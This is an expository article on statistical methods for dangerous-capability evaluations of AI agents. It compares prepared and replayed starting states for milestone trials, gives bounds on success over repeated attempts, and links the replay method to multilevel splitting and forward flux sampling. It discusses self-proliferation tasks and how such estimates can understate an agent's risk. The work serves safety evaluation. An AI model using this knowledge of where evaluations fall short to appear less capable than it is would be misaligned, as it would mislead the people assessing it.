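# Starting Stage Trials from Replayed Prefixes of Real Agent Runs

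## Estimating a rare success one stage at a time

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out a task that would do harm outside the laboratory. Many of these evaluations now test agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that prompts it repeatedly and lets it run commands, edit files or browse the web until it finishes the task or reaches its message limit. Evaluators give the agent a long task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, and try to estimate the probability that it completes the whole task.

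That probability is often small for long tasks, because many steps must all go right. An agent that gets each of 100 necessary steps right 95% of the time, and cannot repair a mistake, finishes about 0.6% of its attempts. At 97% per step, it finishes nearly 5%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can dramatically raise its success rate, so that an ability seems to appear suddenly. Measuring the 0.6% would give evaluators some warning of such a rise.

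Højmark and colleagues note that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks that carry serious risk. The danger depends largely on how many attempts people will make. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a model that gives only safe answers in a small trial and then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. An agent that succeeds once in 400 attempts will probably fail every attempt in a test of ten, but it would succeed about 25 times in 10,000 attempts.

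### Why full runs give so little

A full run is one attempt at the whole task from its normal beginning. Evaluators can estimate the success rate by making many full runs and dividing the number of successes by the number of runs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it requires many runs when success is rare. If the true probability of success is P, evaluators need an average of 1/P runs for each success, or 400 runs if P is 1 in 400.

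Suppose the evaluators can run only 100 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (399/400)^100, or about 78%. There is about a 20% chance that exactly one succeeds, in which case the evaluators report a rate of 1%, four times the true one. No estimate from 100 runs can equal the true rate of 0.25%. At 95% confidence, 100 failures would exclude only rates above about 3%, so they would be consistent with an agent that succeeds once in 40 attempts or one that succeeds once in a million.

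Adding more runs improves the estimate slowly. At this rate, evaluators need about 1,200 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 40,000 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SPROUT*, which describes a system for training coding agents on long tasks, that a single attempt can take hours.

### The product formula

The usual remedy is to divide the task. A milestone is a checkable point of progress that marks the end of one stage: the agent has a working login on a server, say, or a program passes its tests. Write M1, M2 and so on up to Mk for the events of reaching each milestone, with Mk the completion of the task. If every successful run must pass through all the milestones in this order, then

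P(success) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mk | Mk−1)

The bar means "given", so P(M2 | M1) is the probability that the agent reaches the second milestone given that it has reached the first. Since the order is fixed, an agent that reaches one milestone has also reached all the earlier ones.

The gain comes from measuring each stage's success rate separately. A stage trial is an attempt at one stage only, starting as if the agent had already done the earlier stages. The chained estimate of a full run's success rate is the product of the stage success rates. Suppose the 1-in-400 task has two stages, each with a success rate of 1 in 20. Of 100 full runs, about 95 end in the first stage, and only about five reach the second. With 100 stage trials at each stage, the expected number of successes is five at each. The chained estimate then has about a 1% chance of being zero, compared with 78% for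 the estimate from 100 full runs, and a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.5. Højmark and colleagues prove in general that dividing a task never increases the variance of the estimate if each stage gets as many trials as there would be full runs.

This method assumes that the stage trials measure the right factors and that no successful run takes another route. Højmark and colleagues compared chained estimates with full runs and found that the estimates were often too low when any route to the right answer counted as a success.

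### Counting within the same runs

One way to obtain the factors without further assumptions is to count them in full runs. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots that must leave one building, cross the outdoor area, enter another building and find a named object there. Each stage begins exactly where the robot ended the one before. The counts below follow from the paper's 174 missions and the stage rates published for its best system.

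| Stage | Missions that began it | Missions that completed it | Stage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the first building | 174 | 79 | 45.4% |
| Cross the outdoor area | 79 | 63 | 79.7% |
| Enter the second building | 63 | 33 | 52.4% |
| Find the object | 33 | 7 | 21.2% |

Multiplying the four rates cancels the intermediate counts: 79/174 × 63/79 × 33/63 × 7/33 = 7/174, or 4.0%, the share of missions that succeeded. In general, if N0 is the number of full runs and Nk the number that complete the first k stages, the product of the ratios Nk/Nk−1 equals the last count divided by N0. Shu and colleagues stress that this follows from counting alone and does not assume that the stages are independent. Robots that leave the first building in good order may well do better outdoors, but the second ratio already includes that effect because its denominator counts only the robots that left.

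If no run reached a stage, its success rate is undefined because the denominator is zero. Recording the rate as zero would imply, without evidence, that the agent can't pass that stage. The overall success rate in those runs is still zero, but they give no information about the stages they didn't reach.

Ratios like these are often used for diagnosis. *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien et al., 2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, uses them to find each task's bottleneck, because the many episodes that fail early would otherwise hide a hard late stage. In cybersecurity, *ExploitBench* (2026) reports the probability that an agent advances from one step to the next in a sequence of exploitation skills. Four of its agents trigger the software bug but rarely get past the following step, so their rates for later steps rest on few episodes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by contrast, reached Tier 1 in 18 of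 the 21 cases where it reached Tier 2.

Counting stage successes within full runs shows where an agent fails, but it adds no information about the overall success rate. To gain precision, evaluators have to start extra trials at the later stages. The product of the stage rates is then no longer guaranteed to equal the overall rate, because the denominators no longer come from the same runs. Shu and colleagues also tested each of their four skills separately, from starting positions chosen for the purpose. The product of those standalone rates is 7.1%, against 4.0% for complete missions, and they treat such a product as neither a prediction nor a bound. They also caution that the gap alone does not identify its cause, because the standalone tests differ from the missions in starting state, difficulty, history and use of the budget.

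### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for dangerous capabilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided a task into ordered milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each stage. Their tasks included a set on self-proliferation, an agent's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running without human help.

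One of these tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses the record, reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, Phuong and colleagues derived an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the probability that one complete attempt succeeds. Both models are long out of date, but the calculation is still the clearest example of how the product formula can bound a success probability when every trial fails.

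The calculation is Bayesian. Before the trials, the method treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. Ten failures at a milestone shift its distribution towards zero, leaving a mean of 1/12. Multiplying the four milestones' success rates gives a distribution for the success rate of the whole task, with a mean of about 1 in 20,700. The reported bound is the 97.5th percentile of that distribution.

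Applied to forty failed full runs, with the task treated as a single stage, the same method would give a bound of about 1 in 12. The number of failures is the same, but this bound is more than two hundred times higher because the staged estimate multiplies four factors. Part of the difference comes from the starting belief: four independent, evenly spread stage rates imply an average success rate of 1 in 16 before any trials, whereas a single stage implies 1 in 2. Dividing a task more finely therefore lowers the bound even when the agent fails at every stage, which is reasonable only if the stages are separate hurdles and the trials at each one measure the right thing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that a Bayesian bound does not guarantee how often the procedure would err for an agent with a given true rate. The bound also covers only one attempt, and extending it to many attempts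 requires further assumptions about how each failure affects the agent.

### What a stage trial starts from

To start an agent in the middle of a task, evaluators have to supply everything it would have had if it had reached that point by itself. They need to provide the transcript, which is the record of instructions, reasoning, commands and results that the model reads before it acts. They also need to recreate the environment, which includes the files, installed software and running programs on the agent's machine, and sometimes accounts or rented servers elsewhere. Finally, they need to set the agent's remaining budget of messages, time or money.

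These parts have to match. If evaluators restore only the conversation, the transcript may include the installation of a package that the machine lacks. Restoring the working folder as well can still miss software installed elsewhere, as Liu and colleagues point out. Their system saves the whole disk together with the transcript, and only between turns. Halfway through a turn, the model has already issued a batch of commands, so the machine has changed and no transcript matches it yet. Liu and colleagues can leave memory out because they forbid background programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method for browser agents that also saves running programs, but it closes their network connections on restoration and does not guarantee an identical continuation when outside services are involved. For example, if the agent opened an email account with another company,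 restoring the agent's machine does not remove that account.

A prefix is the recorded part of a run up to a chosen point. It consists of the transcript, the state of the environment and the remaining budget. How much of this evaluators must save depends on the task. For the short tasks used by Højmark and colleagues, who allowed 30 messages per attempt, the transcript and the number of messages left were enough.

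Evaluators can build a stage's starting state themselves (a prepared start) or restore it from a prefix of a real run (a replayed start). They often base a prepared start on a human-written solution to the earlier stages, as Phuong and colleagues did. Højmark and colleagues used replayed starts, drawn at random from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone.

In a hypothetical task, an agent must rent a server, install a language model on it and get that model to answer a test message. The first milestone is a working login, which the agent has already reached at the start of the second stage, whether that start is prepared or replayed. For a prepared start, an evaluator rents a server, saves the password in a clearly named file, writes a short transcript of the correct commands and gives the agent 40 messages. For a replayed start, the evaluator restores a run in which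 the agent rented two servers by mistake, saved the password of the wrong one first, filled pages of transcript with error messages and reached the login with 11 messages left.

Real histories contain a lot of such debris. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 restorable states from agents' own attempts at everyday tool-using tasks, each taken just after an error. It kept the surrounding history unchanged, including earlier mistakes that the agent had already undone, whereas the benchmarks that supplied the tasks start every episode from a clean state. It is hard to guess whether debris lowers the chance of passing the next stage, because an agent that struggled to log in has fewer messages left and a longer transcript to read, but may also have learned things about the server that a tidy human solution leaves out.

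The product formula conditions only on the agent having reached a milestone, whatever state it arrives in. Its second factor, P(M2 | M1), is an average over every state in which full runs reach the first milestone, weighted by how often each state occurs. This mix of states is the entry distribution. If half of the arrivals are tidy and pass the next stage 20% of the time, while the other half are messy and pass 2% of the time, the correct factor is 11%. Trials from a tidy state alone would put it near 20%, and trials from a messy state alone would put it near 2%. Either number would fit into the product without any sign of error.

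## The case for starting from prepared states

Evaluators can build a prepared start for a stage that the agent has never reached, which matters most for weak agents. On "Implement paper", neither Gemini model passed the first milestone, so their trials on it produced no run from which to restore a later start. Phuong and colleagues could still test the other three milestones by using prepared states.

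A prepared start can also be the same for every model. Suppose two models each begin the second stage from states restored from their own runs, and one passes twice as often. It may be better at the second stage, or it may have started from better states. If both models begin from one shared state, the starting point can't explain the difference. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) applies this control by giving every model that takes over another agent's work the same earlier history, cut off at the same point. Other evaluators with a copy of the state can rerun the trials. The statistics are simpler too, because all of a model's trials from one fixed state have the same chance of success, as the milestone method's formulas assume.

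A prepared start also leaves out the agent's earlier mistakes. Developers may justify releasing a model with an inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to complete the dangerous task. An agent's failure is weak evidence for this argument if the agent failed because it saved the wrong password, since a small change to its instructions might prevent the mistake, or a human accomplice might supply the right password. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, makes a related recommendation in its guidelines on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. After some basic elicitation, evaluators should examine the remaining failures and treat those that further work would easily fix differently from the rest. A trial that begins with the right password tests whether the agent can do the next stage.

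Finally, prepared starts may err on the safe side by overestimating the agent's chance of success. Let q(s) be the agent's chance of passing a stage from state s. The correct factor in the product formula is the average of q(s) over the entry distribution. If the prepared state is at least as favourable as every state in that distribution, the rate measured from it will be at least that average, apart from sampling error. The chained estimate would then be an upper bound, which is what an inability argument needs. With the earlier example's 20% from the tidy state and a correct factor of 11%, the estimate over four such stages would be 0.16% instead of 0.015%. An estimate eleven times too high might delay a harmless model without making a dangerous one look safe.

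### From a single run to a campaign

An upper bound for one run does not apply to a campaign of hundreds of runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues start from a "clean sheet", a record in which every stage trial failed, and ask how high the probability could still be that a deployed agent completes the task in a campaign of many attempts.

They model the task as a chain of k milestones in a fixed order. The agent's position is the number of milestones it has passed. Each try at the next milestone uses one of B attempts. A success moves the agent forward one milestone, and a failure sends it back to its last saved point. Under full reset, the agent saves nothing, so each failure returns it to the beginning. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure loses only the attempt. Tasks with checkpoints at some milestones fall between the two.

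The reset rule has a large effect on the risk. If the agent passes each of k milestones with the same small probability p, its chance of completing the task within B attempts is roughly B × p^k under full reset and (B × p)^k / k! under full retention, as long as these chances are small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk under full reset and multiplies it by about sixteen under full retention.

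Full retention is often the realistic rule. In the server task, the agent still has its rented server after it fails to install the language model. Operators can also add retention. For agents that operate computers, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes saving the workspace and the agent's context whenever an attempt passes a milestone check, so that the next attempt can resume there.

To connect the trials with a deployed agent, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need three conditions:

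- The agent follows the chain. It skips no milestone, takes no other route, and keeps no more progress after a failure than the reset rule allows.
- Every attempt uses up one unit of the budget.
- After every possible history, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is no higher than the audited rate for that milestone, meaning the agent's success probability in stage trials there.

A history includes all earlier successes and failures, the agent's memory and the state of the program around it. The agent may learn, change tactics or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its next chance above the audited rate.

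Under these conditions, no agent is more likely to finish within the budget than a chain in which each attempt succeeds independently at exactly the audited rate. The proof is by induction on the number of attempts left. With none left, the claim holds trivially. Suppose it holds for some number of attempts, and add one more. Whatever has happened so far, this attempt succeeds with at most the audited probability. Being further along the chain never lowers the chance of finishing, so an agent with a lower chance of moving forward cannot have a higher chance of finishing.

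The condition on routes is already hard to meet. The 97.5% intervals that Højmark and colleagues calculated did not contain the true rate on seven of ten tasks when any route counted. Better starting states would not solve this, because an agent that takes another route may never pass through them.

### What forty failures certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to each Gemini model's forty failures, ten at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts a campaign could contain before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation is conditional, and they make no claim about the models themselves.

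They first find the stage rates that the record cannot exclude. If the rates are p1 to p4, the probability of forty failures is

[(1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)]^10

For 97.5% confidence, the calculation keeps every set of rates that gives this record a probability of at least 1 in 40. Among these sets, the product of the four rates is largest when each rate is 1 − 40^(−1/40), or about 8.8%. The product is then about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,600.

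Under full reset, the agent must pass four milestones in a row. In a campaign of B attempts, this streak can end at any attempt from 4 to B, which gives B − 3 possible positions. The probability of a streak ending at any given position is at most 0.006%, so the risk for the whole campaign is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

The count is somewhat too cautious, because a new streak can begin only when the agent is back at the start, and partly successful passes use up some of the budget. A computer-assisted proof that takes this into account raises the limit to 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. This is the highest limit the method can certify, because at 186 attempts the risk exceeds 1% if all four rates are 8.8%. If the budget is counted in complete runs, each ending at its first failure, the limit is 166 runs.

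Under full retention, the four successes no longer have to be consecutive, so the agent completes the task if at least four of its attempts succeed. With a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, the probability of this is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures are therefore enough to certify only ten attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also vary the number of trials. The figures for full reset come from the simple count of streak positions.

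| Failures at each of the four milestones | Attempts certified under full reset | Attempts certified under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the trials from ten to twenty multiplies the certified budget by fourteen under full reset but does not quite double it under full retention. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures in total under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. Running 16 million trials would be impractical even if prepared starts took little compute.

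Prepared starts let evaluators choose where to run their trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that evaluators can start a trial at any milestone, and they don't account for what it takes to build the states. They prove that, for rare risks, the smallest sufficient clean sheet divides the trials equally among the milestones in the stretches between checkpoints that the agent would still rarely complete within its budget. Suppose three milestones must be passed in one go and a fourth stands alone behind a checkpoint. A large enough budget makes passing the fourth almost certain, so evaluators should run nearly all their trials on the other three.

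### A hidden common cause

All of these budgets assume that the audited rate is a cap after every history. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with a small example why an average is not enough. The task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress, and the budget is two attempts. A hidden variable Z, fixed for the whole campaign, equals 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. Every attempt succeeds if Z is 1 and fails if Z is 0.

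Evaluators who start a new trial at each milestone get a new value of Z each time, so they measure a success rate of r at both. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of r² for the whole task. In a real campaign, however, Z has the same value at both milestones, so the agent passes either both or neither, and the whole task succeeds with probability r.

For instance, suppose one rented server in ten allows outgoing connections, and both stages of a task need them. If evaluators rent a new server for every trial, they will measure a success rate of about 10% at each stage and estimate 1% for the whole task. The true figure is 10%, because an agent that passes the first stage must be on a server that allows connections, so it is certain to pass the second. A new server is therefore a worse starting point for second-stage trials than the server on which the agent has just passed the first stage.

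The measured 10% is a correct average over fresh servers, but the product formula needs the average over runs that have passed the first stage, which is 100%. For a single run, it would be enough if, at each stage, the rate from the prepared state were at least as high as the average over the entry distribution. A campaign with retries needs the stronger condition because the agent's chances can also change after a failure. For example, an agent might pass a stage only 1% of the time on its first attempt but always succeed on the second because it has read the error message. Trials that always restart from the same prepared state would show a 1% pass rate, which suggests a risk of about 2% over two attempts, whereas in a real campaign the agent would always succeed within two attempts.

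The possible error is large. Forty independent failures are consistent, at 97.5% confidence, with a hidden cause that makes every stage succeed together 8.8% of the time. A full run would then also succeed 8.8% of the time, compared with at most 1 in 16,600 if the audited rates are caps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues relate this to an older result on testing software components. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and the components may depend on each other in any way, testing them separately provides no benefit. The same logic applies here because completing a task means passing every milestone. Multiplying the stage rates helps only if this kind of dependence is ruled out.

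### Whether a tidy state is the most favourable

The transport assumption is that an agent's success rates from the states it reaches in deployment, whatever its history, are no higher than those measured from prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their audit does not test this assumption. They warn that it can fail when prepared states differ from those reached in deployment, when attempts share a hidden cause, or when the agent improves from one attempt to the next.

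The available evidence does not support treating every prepared start as conservative. Højmark and colleagues considered using human-written solutions as starting points and found in early experiments that these could shift the results up or down. On one task, a human-written start gave an estimate of 4.3%, although only 1% of full runs succeeded. An upward shift like this is harmless to an inability argument, but a downward shift undermines it, because it means that the agent's own states were more favourable than the one a person had prepared.

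Evaluators can make some parts of a state as favourable as possible, for example by giving the agent the full message budget, a working password and all the software it needs. It is much harder to say which transcript is best. In the server task, an agent that has struggled to log in may have learned that the provider closes idle connections, that one installer always crashes and that the main disk is nearly full. A short transcript of correct commands contains none of this, so an agent that starts from one may have to make the same mistakes during the stage trial. The prepared server may also be too small for the language model the agent would choose to install, whereas the agent might have rented a larger server if it had been working by itself.

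Studies in which one agent takes over another's work show that such losses are plausible. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that one coding agent solved 46.4% of interrupted tasks when it received only the files and 52.5% when it also received the record of the earlier work. One reason, according to *Do Not Restart* (2026), is that the original request and the current state of the environment may not be enough to determine what work remains. But a longer record is not always better. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the transcript while keeping the edited files hurt weaker models that took over from stronger ones, but helped stronger models that took over from weaker ones. More completed work is not always better either. In *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents succeeded less often from nearly finished but faulty work than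 from nothing. These results show that neither tidiness nor progress reliably indicates how favourable a state is. They do not show how often prepared starts are too hard, because most of the states came from other agents rather than from evaluators.

Evaluators could respond by preparing several starts for each stage, adding notes on the problems that agents usually encounter, and using the highest success rate they find. This would protect against the omissions they can foresee. To find the others, they would have to compare the prepared states with states that the agent had reached by itself. No such states exist for a stage that no run has reached, so the assumption is hardest to check where a prepared start is the only option.

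Even a modest error in the audited rates would change the certified budgets considerably. If the agent's real chance at each milestone were twice the audited rate, the product of the four stage probabilities could be sixteen times as large. The budget certified from the forty failures would then fall from 169 attempts to 13 under full reset, by the simple count, and from ten to five under full retention.

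## The case for starting from states the agent really reached

Evaluators do not have to judge how favourable a prepared state is if they start each stage from states that the agent reached by itself. Let h be a prefix that ends when a full run first passes the first milestone, and let q(h) be the agent's chance of passing the second stage from there. The second factor in the product formula is then

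P(M2 | M1) = the sum over all prefixes h of P(h | M1) × q(h)

Here P(h | M1) is the share of arrivals at M1 that have exactly the prefix h, so the factor is the average of q(h) over the entry distribution. Evaluators can't calculate the sum directly, because an agent can reach a milestone through too many different transcripts to list. But they can sample from the entry distribution, because the prefix of any full run that passes the milestone is a random draw from it. If they restore that prefix and let the agent continue once, the trial's chance of success is P(M2 | M1), averaged over the randomness in both the prefix and the continuation.

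Messy prefixes therefore belong in the pool, in the same proportion as in full runs. The measured rate then gives their effect the right weight, even if evaluators don't know whether a transcript full of error messages helps or hurts the agent.

Replayed starts can also account for a hidden common cause. In the earlier example of rented servers that mostly block outgoing connections, evaluators get the true rate of 10% if they restore each successful run on its own server. If they instead copy the saved files to a newly rented server, they get 1% again.

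### The replay algorithm

For a task with k milestones and N trials at each stage, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start N full runs from the normal beginning. Continue each one until it passes the first milestone or fails, for example by using up its messages. Save the prefix of each run at the point where it first passes.
2. Draw one of the saved prefixes at random, restore it, and let the agent continue with fresh randomness until it passes the next milestone or fails. If it passes, save the new, longer prefix. Return the drawn prefix to the pool and repeat until there have been N trials.
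3. Discard the old pool. Use the newly saved prefixes as the pool for the next stage, and continue in this way to the last milestone.
4. At each stage, divide the number of passes by N. Multiply the k rates.

Every saved prefix starts at the beginning of the task. If the agent reaches the first milestone with 11 messages left and uses 4 on the second stage, it begins the third stage with 7. Evaluators draw prefixes with replacement, so some prefixes start several trials and others start none.

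Trials from the same prefix usually diverge soon because the model picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. If evaluators set the model to always pick the most probable word, and the environment is also predictable, every trial from that prefix will be the same and repeating it will add no information.

If no trial passes a stage, the next pool is empty and the estimate is zero, but that zero is not an upper bound. Both Gemini models would have had an estimate of zero on "Implement paper".

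Højmark and colleagues, who took their starting points from the agent's own successful attempts, compare the milestone method with subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure or machine fails. Both methods break a rare event into a series of likelier ones. Subset simulation generates the samples at each level with a Markov chain, a random process that moves from one sample to the next. With an agent, evaluators can instead copy a run that has passed and let it continue.

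### Tidy and messy arrivals

Suppose that 1,000 runs have passed the first milestone of a task and that two more stages remain. Of these runs, 200 arrive in a tidy state and 800 in a messy one. At each remaining stage, a tidy run has a 50% chance of passing and a messy run has a 5% chance. A run that is messy stays messy. The expected numbers are:

| Milestone | Tidy runs | Messy runs | All runs | Rate for the stage |
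|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | – |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 140 | 14.0% |
| Third | 50 | 2 | 52 | 37.1% |

The true chance of completing both stages is 52 in 1,000, or 5.2%, which equals the second stage's rate times the third's (14.0% × 37.1%). The third stage is no easier than the second for either kind of run, but its rate is much higher because the second stage removed most of the messy runs, raising the tidy share from 20% to 71%.

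If evaluators started each stage from a tidy, prepared state, they would measure 50% at both stages and estimate 25% overall, nearly five times the true rate. An overestimate is the safer error for an inability argument.

Evaluators might instead save prefixes only at the first milestone and use the same pool for both the second and third stages. To start the third stage, they could restore an old prefix and add a finished solution to the second stage. The pool would still be 80% messy, so they would measure 14% again and estimate 14% × 14% = 1.96%, less than two fifths of the true value. The estimate would be too low, which is the dangerous direction, even though every prefix in the pool was real.

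The error from reusing the pool also grows with the length of the task. If four stages remain, the true chance is about 1.25%, but the reused pool gives 0.038%, about 33 times too low. Tidy starts give 6.25%, which is still about five times too high. Their error can't exceed a factor of five here because a fifth of the arrivals are tidy.

The replay algorithm avoids this because only trials that pass add a prefix to the next pool. When second-stage trials start from a pool that is 20% tidy, they produce a third-stage pool that is about 71% tidy, without anyone labeling the runs. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, give the general rule for how the mix changes. They divide the arrivals at each threshold into groups with different chances of reaching the next threshold. A group's share at the next threshold is found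 by multiplying each current group's share by the chance that a member passes and arrives in that group, adding these products, and dividing the sum by the overall pass rate. For the tidy runs, this is (0.2 × 0.5) / 0.14, or about 71%.

The same rule covers runs whose condition changes. If half of the messy runs that pass the second stage become tidy during it, the third-stage pool will contain 120 tidy runs and 20 messy ones for every 1,000 runs at the first milestone. The third stage's success rate is then 43.6%, and the true chance of finishing is 6.1%. A renewed pool would reflect the change even if the evaluators never noticed it.

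### Multilevel splitting

Statisticians know this procedure as a form of multilevel splitting. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, trace the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who credited it to John von Neumann. Kahn and Harris were interested in nuclear shielding, where very few simulated particles get through a thick barrier, so a direct simulation uses nearly all its computation on particles that stop early. Splitting divides the barrier into levels and replaces each particle that reaches a new level with several copies, which then move independently.

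If N1 of N0 particles reach the first level, the first rate is N1/N0. If each of them becomes R copies and N2 of these copies reach the second level, the second rate is N2/(R × N1). R is hard to choose because the population dies out with too few copies and grows explosively with too many. Hodgson and colleagues describe a variant, fixed effort splitting, which runs the same number of particles at every level and draws their starting points at random, with replacement, from the survivors. The replay algorithm is this variant applied to agents. It suits an evaluation with a limited budget because the evaluators know the maximum number of trials in advance.

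Researchers have rediscovered splitting many times since 1951, for instance to estimate how often telecommunications networks lose data packets. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a recent version for testing how well networks withstand failures. Whenever a simulated run reaches a new level, the method stores a checkpoint with all the simulator state needed to restart from there.

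Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) also used splitting in machine learning. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, they estimated how often random inputs make a neural network break a rule, such as keeping the same label for an image after a small change. They state the property that the renewed pool depends on: if a set of samples has the right distribution for one level, those that pass the next threshold have the right distribution for the next level.

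Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to single outputs of small language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They estimated the chance that a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token, where that chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They sampled patterns of activity inside the model from a fitted approximation to the patterns that real inputs produce. They acknowledge that the estimate is therefore guaranteed to be unbiased only as far as the approximation matches the real distribution. Prepared starts for agents have the same weakness, and extra trials only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

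Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also place their trials from prepared states in the splitting family, since they too multiply conditional probabilities measured from intermediate states. However, their trials lack the step in which the survivors of one stage become the starting points of the next.

### Forward flux sampling

The method most similar to the replay algorithm is forward flux sampling, which comes from physics. *Simulating rare events in equilibrium or non-equilibrium stochastic systems*, by Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde, describes its use for systems that spend nearly all their time in one condition and very occasionally move to another. The paper's test cases include a genetic switch, a simulated set of chemical reactions that flips from one stable state to another, and a long molecule that an intermittent force drives through a pore.

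The method requires a measure of progress from the initial region to the final one, and a series of interfaces, which are fixed values of that measure. An ordinary simulation runs in the initial region. Each time the system leaves this region and crosses the first interface, the program stores its complete configuration, until it has a large collection. Each trial then starts from a randomly chosen stored configuration and runs until the system reaches the next interface or returns to the initial region. The end points of the successful trials form the collection for the next interface. Allen and colleagues found the method much more efficient than direct simulation in both test cases, but they stored thousands of configurations at the first interface, far more than most agent evaluations could collect.

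They stress that the rates can be multiplied even if a path's earlier history affects what happens after it crosses an interface. Two paths can cross the same interface in different places because of differences that go back to their start, and can then have different chances of crossing the next. The trials start from the places where paths really crossed, so each measured rate is already an average over those histories. For the same reason, the choice of progress measure affects how much simulation the method needs but not its average answer. Evaluators have similar freedom in placing milestones, as long as every successful run passes all of them in order. The design of the interfaces ensures this in the physical simulations, but an agent may find a route that skips milestones or reaches them in a different order.

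Milestoning, a related method, by contrast starts short simulations at each interface from a distribution chosen in advance, often close to equilibrium, and assumes that the system loses its memory between interfaces (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009, *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*). To get an accurate estimate, evaluators who start each stage from a prepared state must similarly assume either that how the agent got there makes no difference or that the prepared state is typical of those the agent reaches.

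### Why the product is right on average

The stage estimates in the replay algorithm depend on one another. If the first pool happens to contain unusually many tidy prefixes, the second stage's rate will probably be too high. The third stage's rate will then probably be too high as well, because its starting states come from the survivors of that pool. When quantities rise and fall together, the average of their product generally differs from the product of their averages, so it seems the chained estimate should be biased.

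The product of the stage pass rates is an unbiased estimate of the probability of passing every milestone, and the proof for two stages is short. Suppose N1 of N0 full runs pass the first milestone, so the first rate is N1/N0. Let q(h) be the probability of passing the second milestone from a saved prefix h. Given these N1 saved prefixes, the expected rate at the second stage is their total q(h) divided by N1. Multiplying the two rates cancels N1 and leaves the total q(h) divided by N0. Each of the N0 runs therefore contributes q(h) if it passed the first milestone and zero otherwise. On average, this contribution equals the probability of passing both milestones.

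Lagnoux and Lezaud extend the result to any number of stages by repeating this kind of argument from one threshold to the next. According to Hodgson and colleagues, Amrein and Künsch gave a rigorous proof in 2011 that repairs a flaw in an earlier argument and covers fixed effort splitting.

An extreme version of the tidy-and-messy example shows how the dependence keeps the estimate correct on average. Suppose each evaluation campaign saves only one prefix at the first milestone, then runs a very large number of trials from it and its successors. One campaign in five will have a tidy prefix and produce an estimate of 25% for the two remaining stages. The other four will have a messy prefix and produce an estimate of 0.25%. No single campaign's estimate is close to 5.2%, but their average is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 5.2%.

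Suppose someone averages each stage's rate over these campaigns and then multiplies the averages. The second and third stages both average 14%, which gives 1.96% again. This is the same error as reusing the first pool, since it gives each original prefix the same weight at the third stage regardless of how many of its trials got that far. Multiplying the rates within each campaign and then averaging the products avoids the error. Allen and colleagues prove in an appendix to their work on the genetic switch that multiplying the stage averages is also correct if each average is taken over the paths that reached that interface, in the proportions in which they reached it.

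Being right on average is a modest guarantee, as the campaign with one prefix makes plain: a small pool can leave a single estimate far from the truth. It also rests on conditions. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove the result for a broad class of splitting methods, whatever the number of copies and whatever the measure of progress. For an agent, their conditions and those of the simpler methods amount to the following:

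- The restored state includes everything that affects the rest of the run. The proof concerns Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the current state. An agent's next step depends on much of what it has done before, but it can still fit the proof if the "state" is the whole prefix.
- Evaluators can tell from the run so far whether the agent has passed the milestone or failed. A grader who reads the rest of the run before deciding whether the login "really worked" would violate this condition.
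- Each continuation uses randomness that is independent of the original run and of the other trials.
- Every prefix that passed has the same chance of being the next starting point, or else the calculation corrects for the unequal chances.
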